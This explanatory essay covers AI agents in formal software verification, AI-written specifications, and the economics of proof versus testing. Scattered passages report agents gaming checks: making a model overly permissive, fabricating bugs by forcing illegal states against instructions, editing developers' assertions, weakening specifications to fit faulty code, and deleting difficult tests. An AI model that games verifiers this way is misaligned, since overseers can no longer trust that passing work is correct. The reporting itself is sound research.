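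SymCrypt is the main cryptographic library in Windows. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* explains that programmers optimise such code for particular processors, so it rarely resembles the algorithm in the official standard. Ho and colleagues wanted to verify the code as written. The tool Aeneas translates programs from the language Rust into Lean. Rust has strict rules about which part of a program may change a piece of memory, so the Lean version can leave out memory and consist of ordinary mathematical functions.

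One simplified example comes from ML-KEM, an encryption method designed to withstand quantum computers. It often needs the remainder of a number x after division by 3,329. Division is slow, so the program multiplies instead:

> q = ⌊x × 1,290,168 / 2³²⌋
>
> result = x − 3,329 × q

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down, which the computer does by dropping the last 32 bits. For x = 5,000, q is 1 and the result is 1,671. The theorem is that for every x below 2 × 3,329, the result is the correct remainder and no step produces a number outside the permitted range. Lean's automation can prove this with two commands, while agents write the harder proofs.

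Ho and colleagues proved full functional correctness for 16,700 lines of Rust, using 237,000 lines of Lean. Some of the Rust code was already in use, and they found minor flaws in it. The rest was experimental optimisations and new algorithms. People still had to check that the specifications matched the official standards. They kept the Lean specifications as close to the standards as possible, ideally line by line, so that a reviewer could compare the two, and ran them on official test values. They also proved general properties, such as that decryption reverses encryption.

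Ho and colleagues' proof has a larger trusted base than the Signal proof in one respect, because it relies on the Rust compiler and Aeneas. It also does not cover whether an attacker could learn a key from the program's timing, which Microsoft tests separately.

ACCORD, Li and colleagues' system for C libraries, lets agents draft the specifications as well as the proofs and revise both when a proof fails. The system proved that 259 functions are memory safe, under stated assumptions, and that two of the programs are also functionally correct. People then reviewed the specifications, which took between ten minutes and eight hours for each of the seven cases.

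That review is short but necessary. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, a function adds an element to a list, but its specification guarantees only that some list exists afterwards. The proof succeeds, but the specification is nearly useless because it doesn't tell a caller whether the new element is in the list or how long the list is now. ACCORD catches some of these weaknesses by checking whether each function guarantees what the next call needs, but a person has to find others. In one library, a reviewer examining a specification that allowed calls only in a certain order found that the code could read outside its own memory. The library's developers have since fixed the bug.

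### Repairing old proofs

Agents can also take over some of the upkeep that proofs need. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (2026), Quentin Ochem, the chief product officer of AdaCore, describes some SPARK code for copying data in memory that he had proved seven years earlier. The code was still correct, but the latest prover could no longer confirm it. He knew how to repair the proof by finding the failed checks, giving the prover more time and adding hints, but he expected this to take several days and kept putting it off.

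Ochem gave the job to an agent, along with the code and his blog post about the original proof. They briefly discussed strategy before the agent started. He thinks the approach works particularly well with SPARK because the code already contained the specifications and much of the reasoning behind the proof. AdaCore sells SPARK tools, and this is one small program, but Ho and colleagues also report that agents do much of the tedious work for them when code or tools change.

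Proof repair suits agents well because the specification already exists and usually stays the same. A reviewer only has to check that the agent has not weakened it or added an assumption. Repair would be harder after a change like the new capability in seL4, which invalidated many invariants.

### Where agents still fail

Agents still fail to prove some of the problems they are given. Yao and colleagues tested CoCo-Prover and several rivals on five collections of verification problems in Lean, with a fixed budget for each system. CoCo-Prover solved every problem in two of the collections and 60.5 per cent of those in Vero, which draws its problems from whole software projects. No rival did better on Vero. A larger budget, or a newer model than the GPT-5.6 Terra used for CoCo-Prover's best results, would probably raise the score. But in a large program, a single missing proof can leave the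 main theorem unproved.

Yao and colleagues argue that software is difficult in a different way from mathematics. A mathematical problem usually builds on definitions and lemmas from an existing library, while each program has its own. Most of the resulting goals are routine, but the proof may depend on a few that need a new idea, such as the right loop invariant. CoCo-Prover is designed to reserve its most expensive reasoning for these, and it cost up to 30.9 per cent less than the strongest rival.

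Some supporters of Lean are more confident. Signal, Lean FRO and the Beneficial AI Foundation are working on Signal Shot, a public effort to verify the Signal protocol and its Rust code. The project presentation *signal shot pre launch* cites the compression program lean-zip as evidence that AI capability is no longer the barrier, and argues that the barrier is now the readiness of the tools. But the AI first rewrote that program in Lean, which made it easier to verify than existing code in another language. After the DeepMind result, DeepMind researcher Swarat Chaudhuri told Wired that there was still "a long distance to go" before the method could cover all the world's software, The Indian Express reports in *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption*.

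### Which comparisons with human effort are fair?

Ho and colleagues have verified the same kind of code with and without AI. Without it, they at first needed about six months to verify one layer of ML-KEM. By September 2026, an agent needed about a week to formalise, implement and verify a whole additional algorithm, followed by a few days of human review. Because the people and the kind of code were the same, this is good evidence that AI saved a lot of time. However, they had also improved Aeneas, built up libraries of lemmas and gained experience in the meantime, so they decline to give a figure for the productivity gain.

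A more modest figure comes from Move, a programming language for blockchains. Its *borrow checker* is the part of the compiler that makes sure programs use references to memory safely. Slides by Lean FRO (2026) report that an AI-assisted proof about the borrow checker took 27 working days, against an estimated five to six months without AI, or four to five times as fast. Comparing times for the same task is fairer than comparing different programs, but the time without AI is only an estimate, and people often misjudge how long a proof will take.

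SafeJIT and seL4 are similar in size, but Ebner spent four weeks on SafeJIT, while the seL4 team spent 11 person-years on its proof, more than 100 times as much effort. However, the seL4 proof establishes full functional correctness, while SafeJIT's establishes only that the program never crashes. Ebner could also build on tools and libraries that did not exist in 2009, including work by Frans Kaashoek and Nickolai Zeldovich, who had used AI agents to verify a small operating-system kernel. On the other hand, SafeJIT's proof extends down to machine code and covers code generated while the program runs. The reduction in effort is surely large, but comparing the two projects cannot show how much of it came from AI.

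The comparison for Signal is the weakest. DeepMind's researchers say that such a task has historically taken expert teams years, but no earlier team had carried out the same proof. Tom's Hardware compares the four weeks spent on Signal with the twenty years that seL4 supposedly took, which confuses years with person-years (ten people working for two years is also 20 person-years). If all nine people named on DeepMind's paper had worked on Signal full time, they would have spent about eight person-months. The four weeks may not include building AlphaProof Code, and the Signal Foundation's earlier work on verifying parts of the code helped, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*.

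DeepMind did the work free of charge and has not disclosed how much it spent. The agents clearly saved a great deal of expert time, but nobody outside the company can tell whether generating 6.5 million lines of proof cost less than paying experts to write a shorter one.

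## Can AI write specifications that people can trust?

The team that verified part of Signal's code spent most of its effort on specifications, even though language models helped write them. Proofs are easier for agents, partly because the checker rejects any nonsense they write, as the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann points out in *Prediction* (2025). A tool can also check a specification's grammar, and sometimes whether it contradicts itself, but no similar checker can confirm that it matches what people want, which is often recorded only in a few sentences of English.

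An experiment at Anthropic suggests how much it helps to know the rule in advance. Researchers tested whether the language model Claude Mythos 5 could find 21 known logic bugs, most of them in the database SQLite and the image library image-png. In one method, the model attempted an informal proof that the code was correct. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that this exposed all 21 bugs when the researchers told the model which rule the code should follow, but only eight when the model had to infer the rule from the code. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of knowing the rule, because being told it also gives the model a strong hint about where to look.

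### How a bug becomes the rule

Suppose an online shop wants free shipping for orders of €50 or more, but the programmer has written the condition as "total > 50". An agent that derives the specification from the code may write:

> Shipping is free exactly when total > 50.

The proof succeeds, and customers who spend exactly €50 still pay for shipping. If the specification correctly said total ≥ 50, the proof would fail and the shop would learn of the mistake. The agent could also write a specification too weak to catch the mistake, such as one that only requires the shipping fee to never be negative, and that proof would succeed too.

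Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, measured how often this happens. They took 1,403 short C programs that people had written for programming contests, 903 of which gave wrong answers. They gave three language models each program and the contest's task description, without telling them that the program might be wrong. The models wrote specifications for Frama-C, which tried to prove that each program satisfied its specifications.

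Only about a quarter of the wrong programs received a specification that was valid and faithful to the task. Many of the others got one that Frama-C could not read or that was wrong in some other way. The wrong program passed in 185 of 2,709 attempts (7 per cent). In 111 of these, the specification described what the faulty code did, and in the other 74 it was too weak to expose the error.

Only 18 per cent of the correct programs passed, compared with 7 per cent of the wrong ones. If a company checked equal numbers of correct and wrong programs this way, about 27 of every 100 that passed would be wrong. For GPT-5.5, the strongest of the three models, the figure would be 13.

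On correct programs, 23 per cent of the proofs succeeded when the models saw only the code, and 18 per cent when they also saw the description of the task. One task asked for the number of cells in a diamond that grows by a ring of cells at each step. The program used the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1. A model that saw only the code copied the formula into the specification, and the proof succeeded at once. A model that also saw the description defined the diamond step by step, following the description, and Frama-C could not prove that this definition matches the formula, because the proof requires induction. A company that judges its agents by the number of successful proofs would therefore reward them for copying the code.

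Letting the models revise their specifications raised the share of faithful specifications for incorrect programs from 25 to 29 per cent. GPT-5.5 did best after one revision and then got worse, perhaps because a model may respond to a failed proof by changing the specification to match the faulty code. All these figures probably understate what current agents could achieve, because Wang and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning and could not automatically classify some of the more complicated specifications.

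### What a correct specification is worth

Contest problems are small and have complete descriptions. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. Each issue comes with a description of the problem, the developers' fix, and hidden tests that a new fix should pass. Agents used all three to write a formal specification for each issue.

In one issue, the plotting library matplotlib cut off part of certain histograms because it calculated the limits of the plot from a simplified outline. The specification describes a box around the points of the full outline:

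> xmin ≤ x ≤ xmax and ymin ≤ y ≤ ymax for every point (x, y). Each side of the box touches at least one point.

The second line is necessary because a box that is much too large would satisfy the first.

The proofs cover only new or changed code. When this code calls other functions, the proof relies on short assumptions about them, which the agents tested against the real functions. The verification tools also required a version of the fix in a language they support, so a person or an agent has to confirm that the verified version behaves the same as the Python patch.

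Without a specification, Claude Opus 4.8 fixed 85 per cent of the issues according to the hidden tests. An AI auditor then searched for inputs on which the patches that passed behaved differently from the developers' fixes, and found some for 134 of the 425 patches. That is nearly a third, although Ma and his colleagues describe it as about a quarter. Some of the 134 may still be correct, because an issue may leave some behaviour undefined, and the developers' choice may not be the only sensible one.

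When the agent received the correct formal specification, its success rate on the tests rose to 95 per cent. Some of the gain came from learning which functions to change, since that information alone raised the rate to 88 per cent. The rest came from a precise statement of what the developers wanted, written by agents that had seen the answer. The statement did not need mathematical notation, since a specification in structured English raised the rate to 98 per cent.

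The formal version did better under stricter checks. With the formal version, about 94 per cent of the patches also came with a proof, and AI judges found that the proved code matched the patch. With the English version, only 80 per cent of the patches passed the tests and survived the auditor's search for differences from the developers' fix. But these are different checks, so the gap between 94 and 80 does not measure the value of formality alone.

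When the agent had to write its own specification first, it fixed no more issues than it did without one. In a separate test, a panel of three AI auditors accepted only 56 per cent of the specifications it wrote. A fix often involves several functions, and the usual fault was that the agent described some of them correctly and left out the rest. The auditors rejected 92 per cent of the specifications for issues that the agent failed to fix, but also 51 per cent of those for issues it fixed. Even when the agent produced a good patch, a proof based on its own specification would often have left part of the required behaviour unchecked.

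### Finding bugs with imperfect specifications

Deriving specifications from code can still be very useful for finding bugs. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of agents that writes TLA+ models of existing software without human help. The agents found 249 bugs in 48 open-source systems, including the database MongoDB and parts of the compiler GCC, and 207 of them were new. The team reported 89, and developers have confirmed 68 so far. Checking a system typically took less than four hours and cost $57, whereas the researchers had earlier spent months writing such specifications by hand.

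Specula first looks for invariants. It cites code and comments as evidence for 87 per cent of them, but also uses bug reports, earlier fixes, tests and documentation. A specification derived from a program can reveal a mistake in it because these sources often contradict the code, or one part of the code contradicts another.

Next, the agents write a model of the code, run the real program and check that the model allows everything the program did. An agent can pass this check by making the model too permissive. In the storage system Kudu, a server that receives new log entries should delete old ones only if they conflict with the new ones. To make the model fit a recorded run, an agent let the server overwrite the rest of its log every time. The model then matched the recording, but a model checker found that a delayed message could delete an entry that the servers had already agreed to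 keep. This violated one of the invariants, so the agent had to correct the model.

When the model checker finds a violation in a model that fits the code, the agents try to make the real program fail in the same way. About half of the violations that reached this stage were false alarms, usually caused by a mistake in the model or an invariant. Specula can therefore work with imperfect specifications, because a rule that is too strict only wastes time. But a missing rule causes no alarm, so a clean result does not show that a system is correct.

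A bug can also be hard to tell from a deliberate decision. In Raft, the protocol that MongoDB's replication is based on, a server reports an entry as committed only when most servers have stored it permanently. MongoDB can be configured to report it sooner, when most servers have it in memory. Specula inferred from the code's history that the developers had chosen this for speed, and wrote a weaker invariant. That was reasonable, but an agent might also have weakened the invariant if a programmer had introduced the same behaviour by mistake and described it confidently.

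Specula's results depend heavily on the model it uses. In the same five systems, it found 62 bugs with Claude Opus 4.8, ten with the weaker Sonnet 4.6, and none with Haiku 4.5. Sonnet also produced six fake bugs by forcing the running program into an illegal state, which its instructions prohibited.

### Why the scores disagree

Specula's models earned a perfect score on a benchmark for TLA+ specifications of real code. By contrast, Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?*, tested 30 language models and report that at most 8.6 per cent of the specifications were semantically correct. They asked each language model to write 26 specifications from the English comments in existing TLA+ files, using four kinds of prompt for the 25 freely available models and one for the five commercial models.

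The 8.6 per cent is the average of the 25 free models with the best prompt, so it is not an upper limit. A small DeepSeek model succeeded in 14 of its 26 attempts, or 54 per cent. GPT-5 succeeded in 7, but only with a prompt on which the free models never succeeded. The free models' zero scores on three prompts are weak evidence about their ability, because nearly all of those failures came from problems such as missing files. On the other hand, "semantically correct" meant only that a model checker accepted the specification, so a specification could pass without describing what the comments said.

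*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test on 164 short programming tasks. A specification had to accept the correct output for hundreds of inputs and reject ten wrong outputs, and a language model had to prove each acceptance in Rocq. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, succeeded on 28 per cent of the tasks. But when the researchers tested specifications written and reviewed by experts, only 30 per cent were proved to accept the correct outputs. The model that wrote the proofs was too weak to confirm good specifications, so the 28 per cent doesn't measure how many of Gemini's specifications were good.

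The studies used different models, gave them different tools and counted different things as correct:

| Study | Models and tools | What counted as correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisharat and colleagues | 25 free models, one attempt without feedback | A model checker accepts it | 8.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | Three models, one attempt | It is faithful to the task although the program is wrong | 25% |
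| Yang and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro Preview, up to three attempts at each proof | It provably accepts correct outputs, with no proof that it accepts a wrong one | 28% |
| Ma and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 as an agent with a verifier | AI auditors find no serious fault | 56% |
| Cheng and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 with Specula's tools and repeated repair | The model runs, matches the code and satisfies invariants written by people | 100% |

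Better models and tools explain part of the range in scores. On the five systems in the last row, Opus 4.8 scored 81 per cent without Specula. But the tasks in the first and last rows also differ, since comments leave out much that code makes explicit. The criteria in the second and last rows can conflict. An agent that described a faulty program perfectly would match the code, as Specula's models must, but would fail Wang's test because its description would include the fault. So a high score for matching code is not evidence that an agent can tell what the code should have done.

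### Fuzz tests as specifications

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a company that specialises in software verification, announced a project that largely avoids writing new specifications. Many open-source libraries already have a fuzz harness, which passes a fuzzing tool's random bytes to the library. As Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain, the project combines the library and its harness into one program and automatically generates a theorem about it:

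> For every input smaller than 64 MB, the program ends normally.

Extra checks in the program turn memory errors into crashes, so the theorem rules out memory errors as well. Some harnesses also check that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, and their theorems cover that property. Claude agents then wrote proofs in Rocq, typically about 600,000 lines long. When an agent found a real bug, it repaired the library and proved the theorem for the repaired version. An agent could have made the proof trivial by removing most of the program, so the project penalised changes to the code and kept a record of them for auditing.

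The agents completed proofs for 239 entry points (the functions that a fuzzing tool calls to run a harness) in 123 libraries and found hundreds of bugs. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, one bug in an image decoder appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory, which random testing is unlikely to reach. The agents also found a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files. The theorem is simple enough for anyone to understand, and people had written the harnesses before the agents started. However, the proofs cover versions of the libraries for RISC-V processors, running in a single-threaded model of Linux. Most phones and computers use other processors, so they run different machine code.

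Lim and colleagues, who have worked on fuzzing for more than a decade, object that a fuzz harness was never meant to be a specification. It usually calls the library in one fixed order, and the proof covers only that order. They illustrate this with a small library for reading a stream of bytes. A program opens the stream, reads from it as often as it likes, and closes it. If cap is the length of the stream and pos is how far the program has already read, a request for len bytes should return at most:

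> min(len, cap − pos)

The library has a bug and uses min(len, cap) instead. The harness opens the stream, reads once and closes it. On the first read pos is 0, so the two formulas agree and the proof succeeds. But if a program reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream, the second read runs from position 40 to 80, 16 bytes past the end.

The objection is sound, although not every harness is so limited. One bug that RBC-Ukraine lists depended on the order of file operations, which suggests that at least one harness could produce more than one order. Still, Lim's team found that the harnesses for 29 of the libraries with published proofs used, on average, only 22 per cent of the available functions.

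As a remedy, the team proposes a *verification harness*, which interprets its input as a list of calls. One byte might mean "open" and the next "read", so every order of calls has a matching input. The harness skips calls that the library's documentation forbids, such as reading from a closed stream. Agents worked out these rules from the code and documentation, and people then reviewed the harnesses and checked the rules against the documentation. On average, the new harnesses use 89 per cent of a library's functions. The researchers left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, which have more than 2,000 functions each, because nobody could properly review a harness that large.

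Nobody has yet proved that a library never crashes under one of these harnesses. Such a proof needs an invariant that holds after any number of calls, which in this case is that `pos` never exceeds `cap`. Lim and colleagues have published the harnesses as a challenge, and ordinary fuzzing with them has already found new bugs.

The team says that a proof about such a harness covers every program that uses the library correctly, but this is true only if the harness includes every legal use. The paper's own example omits some. It never has two streams open at once, which the team counts as legal. It also never opens a stream longer than 255 bytes, because a single byte gives the length, and it never fills its 64-byte buffer, which the original fuzz harness did. A reviewer can find such gaps in 50 lines of code, but they would be easy to miss in the harness for a library with hundreds of functions.

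Another option is to let agents build the harness but not choose the property. In *Towards Agentic Proof Harness Engineering*, Shanmuganathan, Richter and Wehrheim (2026) used assertions that developers had already written into the code of curl, a program for transferring data, and libuv, a library for input and output. An assertion states what should be true at some point in a program. Using the agent's harnesses, a verifier found all three historical errors in the experiment. In libuv, the error was in the assertion itself, which wrongly rejected the last valid character code in Unicode. So people can also write the wrong rule, and a verifier can expose it when the code conflicts with it. The agents sometimes tried to change the developers' assertions, so the researchers had to restrict what the agents could edit.

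### Ways to check a specification

People can test a specification before they try to prove a program correct. One task in Yang's study is to sort every third number in a list, starting with the first, and leave the others in place. For the list 5, 8, 6, 2, the right answer is 2, 8, 6, 5. If an agent mistakenly requires the whole list to be in order, the specification will reject this answer, which reveals the mistake. But if the specification requires only that the output contain the same numbers as the input, it will accept this answer and every other correct one. Tests with correct answers therefore can't reveal that a specification is too weak, and they cover only the cases somebody thought of.

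Deliberately broken programs help find weak specifications. If a programmer changes the sorting program to sort only every second number, it returns 5, 8, 6, 2 unchanged. The weak specification accepts this output too, so it needs another condition. Ma and colleagues used each project's original faulty code as the first broken program and produced more by changing one operator at a time.

This method works well for the functions a specification describes but can miss those it leaves out. When Opus 4.8 wrote its own specifications for the Python issues, only 4 per cent accepted faulty versions of the functions they covered, but 42 per cent failed to cover everything the issue required. Disabling random parts of the whole program, as Fonseca's team did with IronFleet, is a better way to find such omissions.

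People who don't read formal logic can judge a specification by its consequences. For example, an engineer could have derived from the braking rules of the Airbus that crashed in Warsaw that the pilot cannot use the thrust reversers if only one main landing leg carries weight. A pilot can say whether that is acceptable without seeing a formula. An agent could produce hundreds of such statements, but experts have time to review only some, and the important one may not be among them. Experts can also misjudge situations they have never encountered. A pilot who had always landed on both legs at almost the same time might have seen no danger in the rule.

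If two people or agents write specifications independently, a tool can look for cases where the specifications differ. Given the instruction "free shipping from €50", one might write total > 50 and the other total ≥ 50. The tool would report an order of exactly €50, and the shop could decide whether it ships free. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes a similar check on a proof by Claude agents. A program confirmed that the theorem they had proved was the same as the version other people had written for Lean's mathematical library.

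Few programs have a second specification to compare with, and two agents running on the same language model may misread a requirement in the same way. Two specifications can also agree on every example tested and still differ on others. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system that proves which language model produced a given reply. Its two programs for checking these proofs, one in Lean and one in C++, agreed on every test. But Anthropic does not promise that its paper, the Lean version of the protocol and the running code all match, and says someone has to compare the Lean statements by hand.

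In an adversarial review, a person or agent tries to write a wrong program that satisfies the specification, or to find correct behaviour that the specification forbids. If the histogram specification had lacked its second line, a reviewer could have submitted a program that always makes the box ten times too large. This can uncover faults that no simple change to a program would produce. But a reviewer who finds nothing may only have looked in the wrong place, so Ma and colleagues treat their AI auditors' verdicts as evidence, not proof.

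The auditors who checked the 500 specifications for the Python issues could also compare them with the developers' finished fixes. A team building something new has no such fix. If its reviewers find a requirement with two possible meanings, they have to ask the people who want the system, as Galois had to ask the PDF Association about an image with two widths.

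## Does AI change when formal verification pays?

Asking people what they want takes time, as does every other part of a verification project, so a company has to decide whether the result is worth the money. For most systems, Kleppmann wrote in 2025, proving the bugs away would cost more than the bugs themselves are likely to. Put as a rule, a company should verify a component if:

> cost of specification + cost of proof + cost of upkeep < expected loss avoided

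The expected loss avoided is the company's expected loss with whatever testing and review it would do instead of the proof, minus its expected loss with the proof. If the proof makes some of that testing and review unnecessary, the saving also belongs on the right-hand side.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a company wants to verify a component of 10,000 lines at $400 a line, which is near the published figures for seL4. The total is $4 million. The other numbers in this example are invented. If a fifth of the money pays for the specification, and AI makes the proof and its upkeep ten times cheaper, the new cost is:

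> $0.8 million + $3.2 million / 10 = $1.12 million

The specification now accounts for 71 per cent of the total cost, and even if the proofs were free, the project would still cost at least $0.8 million. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a principle from computer science that speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the other parts come to dominate. Here, making four fifths of the work ten times cheaper makes the whole project only 3.6 times cheaper.

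This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that specifications take a fifth of the effort. The seL4 team spent half a person-year writing specifications and 11 person-years on the proof, so specifications took about 4 per cent of the effort. With that share, the cost would fall to about $0.56 million. But the half-year probably leaves out many corrections the team made to the specification during the proof.

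Now suppose that a serious failure would cost the company $50 million, and that the proof lowers the chance of one from 5 per cent to 1 per cent over the component's life. The proof then reduces the expected loss by 4 per cent of $50 million, or $2 million. The company would lose $2 million by verifying the component at the old price and gain $0.88 million at the new one.

### More bugs found and more code written

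AI also affects the right-hand side of the rule, because it helps attackers find flaws. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that AI now finds and exploits bugs so easily that the standard defences no longer suffice. Anthropic sells models that can do this and also write the proofs, but its disclosure counts support the first half of the argument. By 2 November 2026, a year of searching open-source software with Claude models had found 37,966 suspected vulnerabilities. Anthropic reports that outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 per cent of those.

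People cannot check and fix vulnerabilities as fast as AI finds them. Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to the maintainers of 680 projects, more than half of them without an outside firm's check, and it knew of fixes for only 629. Some of the reports were only days old, so the share with a fix will rise. Until the flaws are fixed, an attacker with a similar model may find them too.

Galois thinks defenders will lose this race. Its *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* describes how Mozilla used AI to fix 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in a month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Galois finds this alarming because defenders have to find every bug, while an attacker needs only one. Mozilla, by contrast, believes that the number of defects is limited and that defenders can finally find them all. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, quotes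 this view and adds that Mozilla's post never mentions formal verification (Buterin 2026, *Vitalik*). Mozilla may be right about Firefox, which has a large professional team, but the 629 fixes suggest that many smaller projects are in a worse position.

A simple proof would have ruled out many of these flaws. Anthropic lists about 95 of its findings that have public entries in CVE, the standard catalogue of vulnerabilities. Roughly two thirds are memory errors, such as writing outside a buffer, which a proof can rule out without a new specification. Most of the others would have required one. For example, the cryptographic library wolfSSL let anyone forge a certain kind of signature by setting both of its numbers to zero, which a program can allow without misusing memory.

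Vulnerability counts overstate losses, however. Tech Trenches' *Why AI Security Tools Still Need Your Engineers* cites a finding by the security company VulnCheck that attackers used only about 1 per cent of the vulnerabilities catalogued in 2025. That share may rise now that AI can write attacks too. If AI doubled the chance of a serious failure in the example, both with and without the proof, the loss avoided by the proof would double to $4 million.

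Agents also write code faster than people can check it. Will Wilson, who runs the testing company Antithesis, says in Signals and Threads' *Why Testing is Hard and How to Fix it* (2026) that ten agents writing code at once would not make him faster if he could not review their work. Futurism's *A Grim Truth Is Emerging in Employers' AI Experiments* reports that after major outages, Amazon made junior and mid-level engineers get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. A proof that replaced some of this review would save expensive engineering time.

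Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people read it. The Microsoft team verifying the cryptographic library SymCrypt may be close to working this way. Slides by Lean FRO quote team member Son Ho as saying, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." But SymCrypt's algorithms come with official standards, and a team without such a standard would have to spend some of the time it saved reviewing its own specification.

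### Cheaper tests compete with cheaper proofs

Better testing leaves less loss for a proof to prevent, and AI makes testing cheaper too. Searching a typical system for bugs with the Specula agents cost $57. Antithesis runs a customer's software in a simulated environment, causes faults such as lost messages, and replays any failure exactly. Antithesis (2025) announced a $105 million funding round led by Jane Street, a trading firm and customer, and said its revenue had grown more than twelvefold in two years.

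Suppose that AI-assisted testing halves the chance of failure in the example from 5 to 2.5 per cent. It leaves the 1 per cent that remains after a proof unchanged, because those failures come from causes that neither method catches. The table also shows what happens if attackers then become twice as likely to succeed:

| Situation | Chance of failure without proof | Chance of failure with proof | Loss avoided by proof |
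|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary testing | 5% | 1% | $2 million |
| AI-assisted testing | 2.5% | 1% | $0.75 million |
| AI-assisted testing and more successful attackers | 5% | 2% | $1.5 million |

The proof pays in the first and third cases at a cost of $1.12 million. In the second case it would not pay even if the proof were free, because the specification alone costs $0.8 million. So a company should not necessarily buy more proof when proof gets cheaper.

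The calculation slightly understates the case for proof, because good tests need specifications too. A tool like Wilson's needs a list of the properties that should always hold before it can report that one has failed. A company that has stated those properties for its tests has already written part of the specification for a proof. Buterin regards tests, type systems (which check, for instance, that nobody adds a number to a name) and proofs as forms of one method, in which programmers express what they want in several ways and a computer checks whether the versions agree.

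Whether testing or proof is the better choice also depends on the code. Wilson points out that if a function takes a single 32-bit number, a computer can try all 4.3 billion or so inputs. He thinks some other problems call for proof. Code that reads files from strangers is a likely candidate, since an attacker can search for a rare input that random tests never reach.

Proof is also more worthwhile where a small piece of code is responsible for much of the risk. Rust normally prevents memory errors, but programmers can mark sections of code as "unsafe" and take responsibility for some of the checks. According to the Lean FRO slides, unsafe code accounts for about two thirds of the vulnerabilities in Rust software. A team at Google is building Anneal, a tool that lets programmers write Lean specifications in the comments beside unsafe code, where they already describe its safety conditions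 in prose.

### Forecasts and investments

In December 2025 Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. He guessed that only a few hundred people in the world could write proofs about large systems, and he expected AI agents to write them without expert guidance within a few years. He suspected that the main obstacle would then be cultural, because people would not have noticed the change.

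The proofs of 2026 support Kleppmann's forecast about cost. They are weaker evidence about whether verification will become mainstream, because AI companies and verification specialists did most of the work, often on code with an official standard or for a property as simple as "never crashes". Kleppmann recognised that specifications would become the difficult part, but still saw this as progress because writing a specification is much quicker than writing a proof by hand. He is right about that, but companies will increasingly compare the cost of a specification with the cost of an agent's proof, which makes specifications look expensive.

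Investors have backed the forecast with large sums. The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* reports that Axiom Math, a year-old company with about 20 employees, raised $200 million in March 2026 at a $1.6 billion valuation. Its rival Harmonic raised $120 million at a $1.45 billion valuation, and Nvidia joined that round, according to Axios' *Nvidia investing in math AI startup Harmonic* (2026).

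Newer companies have started with software. TrustList's *&Truth raises $70m seed to prove code safe with AI-built proofs* names the founders of &Truth as the computer scientists Clark Barrett and Ilya Sergey and the former investment manager Chris Hsu. Kim (2026), in *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification*, notes that the company disclosed neither its investors nor its valuation. The London company Sequent raised much less, $2.2 million in November, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent to mathematically prove*.

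These sums show that investors expect a market, but not that customers already save money. Axiom and Harmonic began by solving mathematical problems, so their valuations partly reflect hopes unrelated to software. Harmonic extended its model, Aristotle, to C programs and chip designs only in October 2026, according to CNA's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification*. The American fusion laboratory DIII-D said that Aristotle recreated some of its reactor-control software in four hours, using a single paper and a 254-word prompt. That would save a lot of time if the paper covers everything the controller has to do, but somebody at the laboratory still has to judge whether it does.

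Barrett argues that the methods behind AI's recent mathematical proofs can also verify software. Cade Metz of the *New York Times* cautions that software is much messier than mathematics and that designers cannot foresee everything that will go wrong once people use a program.

### Warnings from people who verify and test software

June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who helped to verify seL4, now run the verification company Proofcraft. They warn that developers who let AI write their specifications may feel safer than they are, the business magazine Inc. Russia reports. If a proof of the wrong property persuades a company to drop a test that would have found the bug, the company has not only wasted money on the proof but also raised its expected loss. Proofs of the wrong property did occur in Wang and colleagues' experiment, where some faulty contest programs passed against specifications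 that described the fault.

According to the same magazine, Wilson's company has spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and its own tests then found more flaws in the verified code. Wilson has a commercial interest in this result because he sells tests, but his experience fits what researchers found in the three verified distributed systems, where the bugs were outside the proved protocols.

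Wilson also worries about how agents respond to verification. He says older tools that generated programs from specifications behaved like evil genies, producing programs that matched the specification exactly but were useless. Language models do better because they guess what the user probably means, but he suspects that a strict checker that keeps rejecting their work makes them behave more like the older tools. He has seen agents delete difficult tests, and he thinks they might also make a program's structure steadily worse to satisfy a verifier. A reviewer can notice a deleted test or a changed theorem fairly easily, but unmaintainable code is harder to notice and would add to the cost of upkeep.

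Proofs about code cannot prevent every loss. In April 2026 thieves took $292 million from KelpDAO's bridge, a service that moves assets between blockchains. Runtime Verification, a company that sells formal methods, found that every audited component on the blockchain had worked as specified. The attackers got in through the operational systems around those components.

Buterin takes a middle view and expects software to divide into a secure core and an insecure edge. Programs at the edge would run with only the permissions they need, and people could tolerate more bugs in them, because a program with minor bugs is often better than no program. The core would include operating-system kernels and Ethereum itself, and developers would keep it small and use AI's extra capacity to prove it correct. He thinks proof is most suitable when the goal is much simpler than the program, as with a cryptographic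 system that only has to show that a computation gave a certain result.

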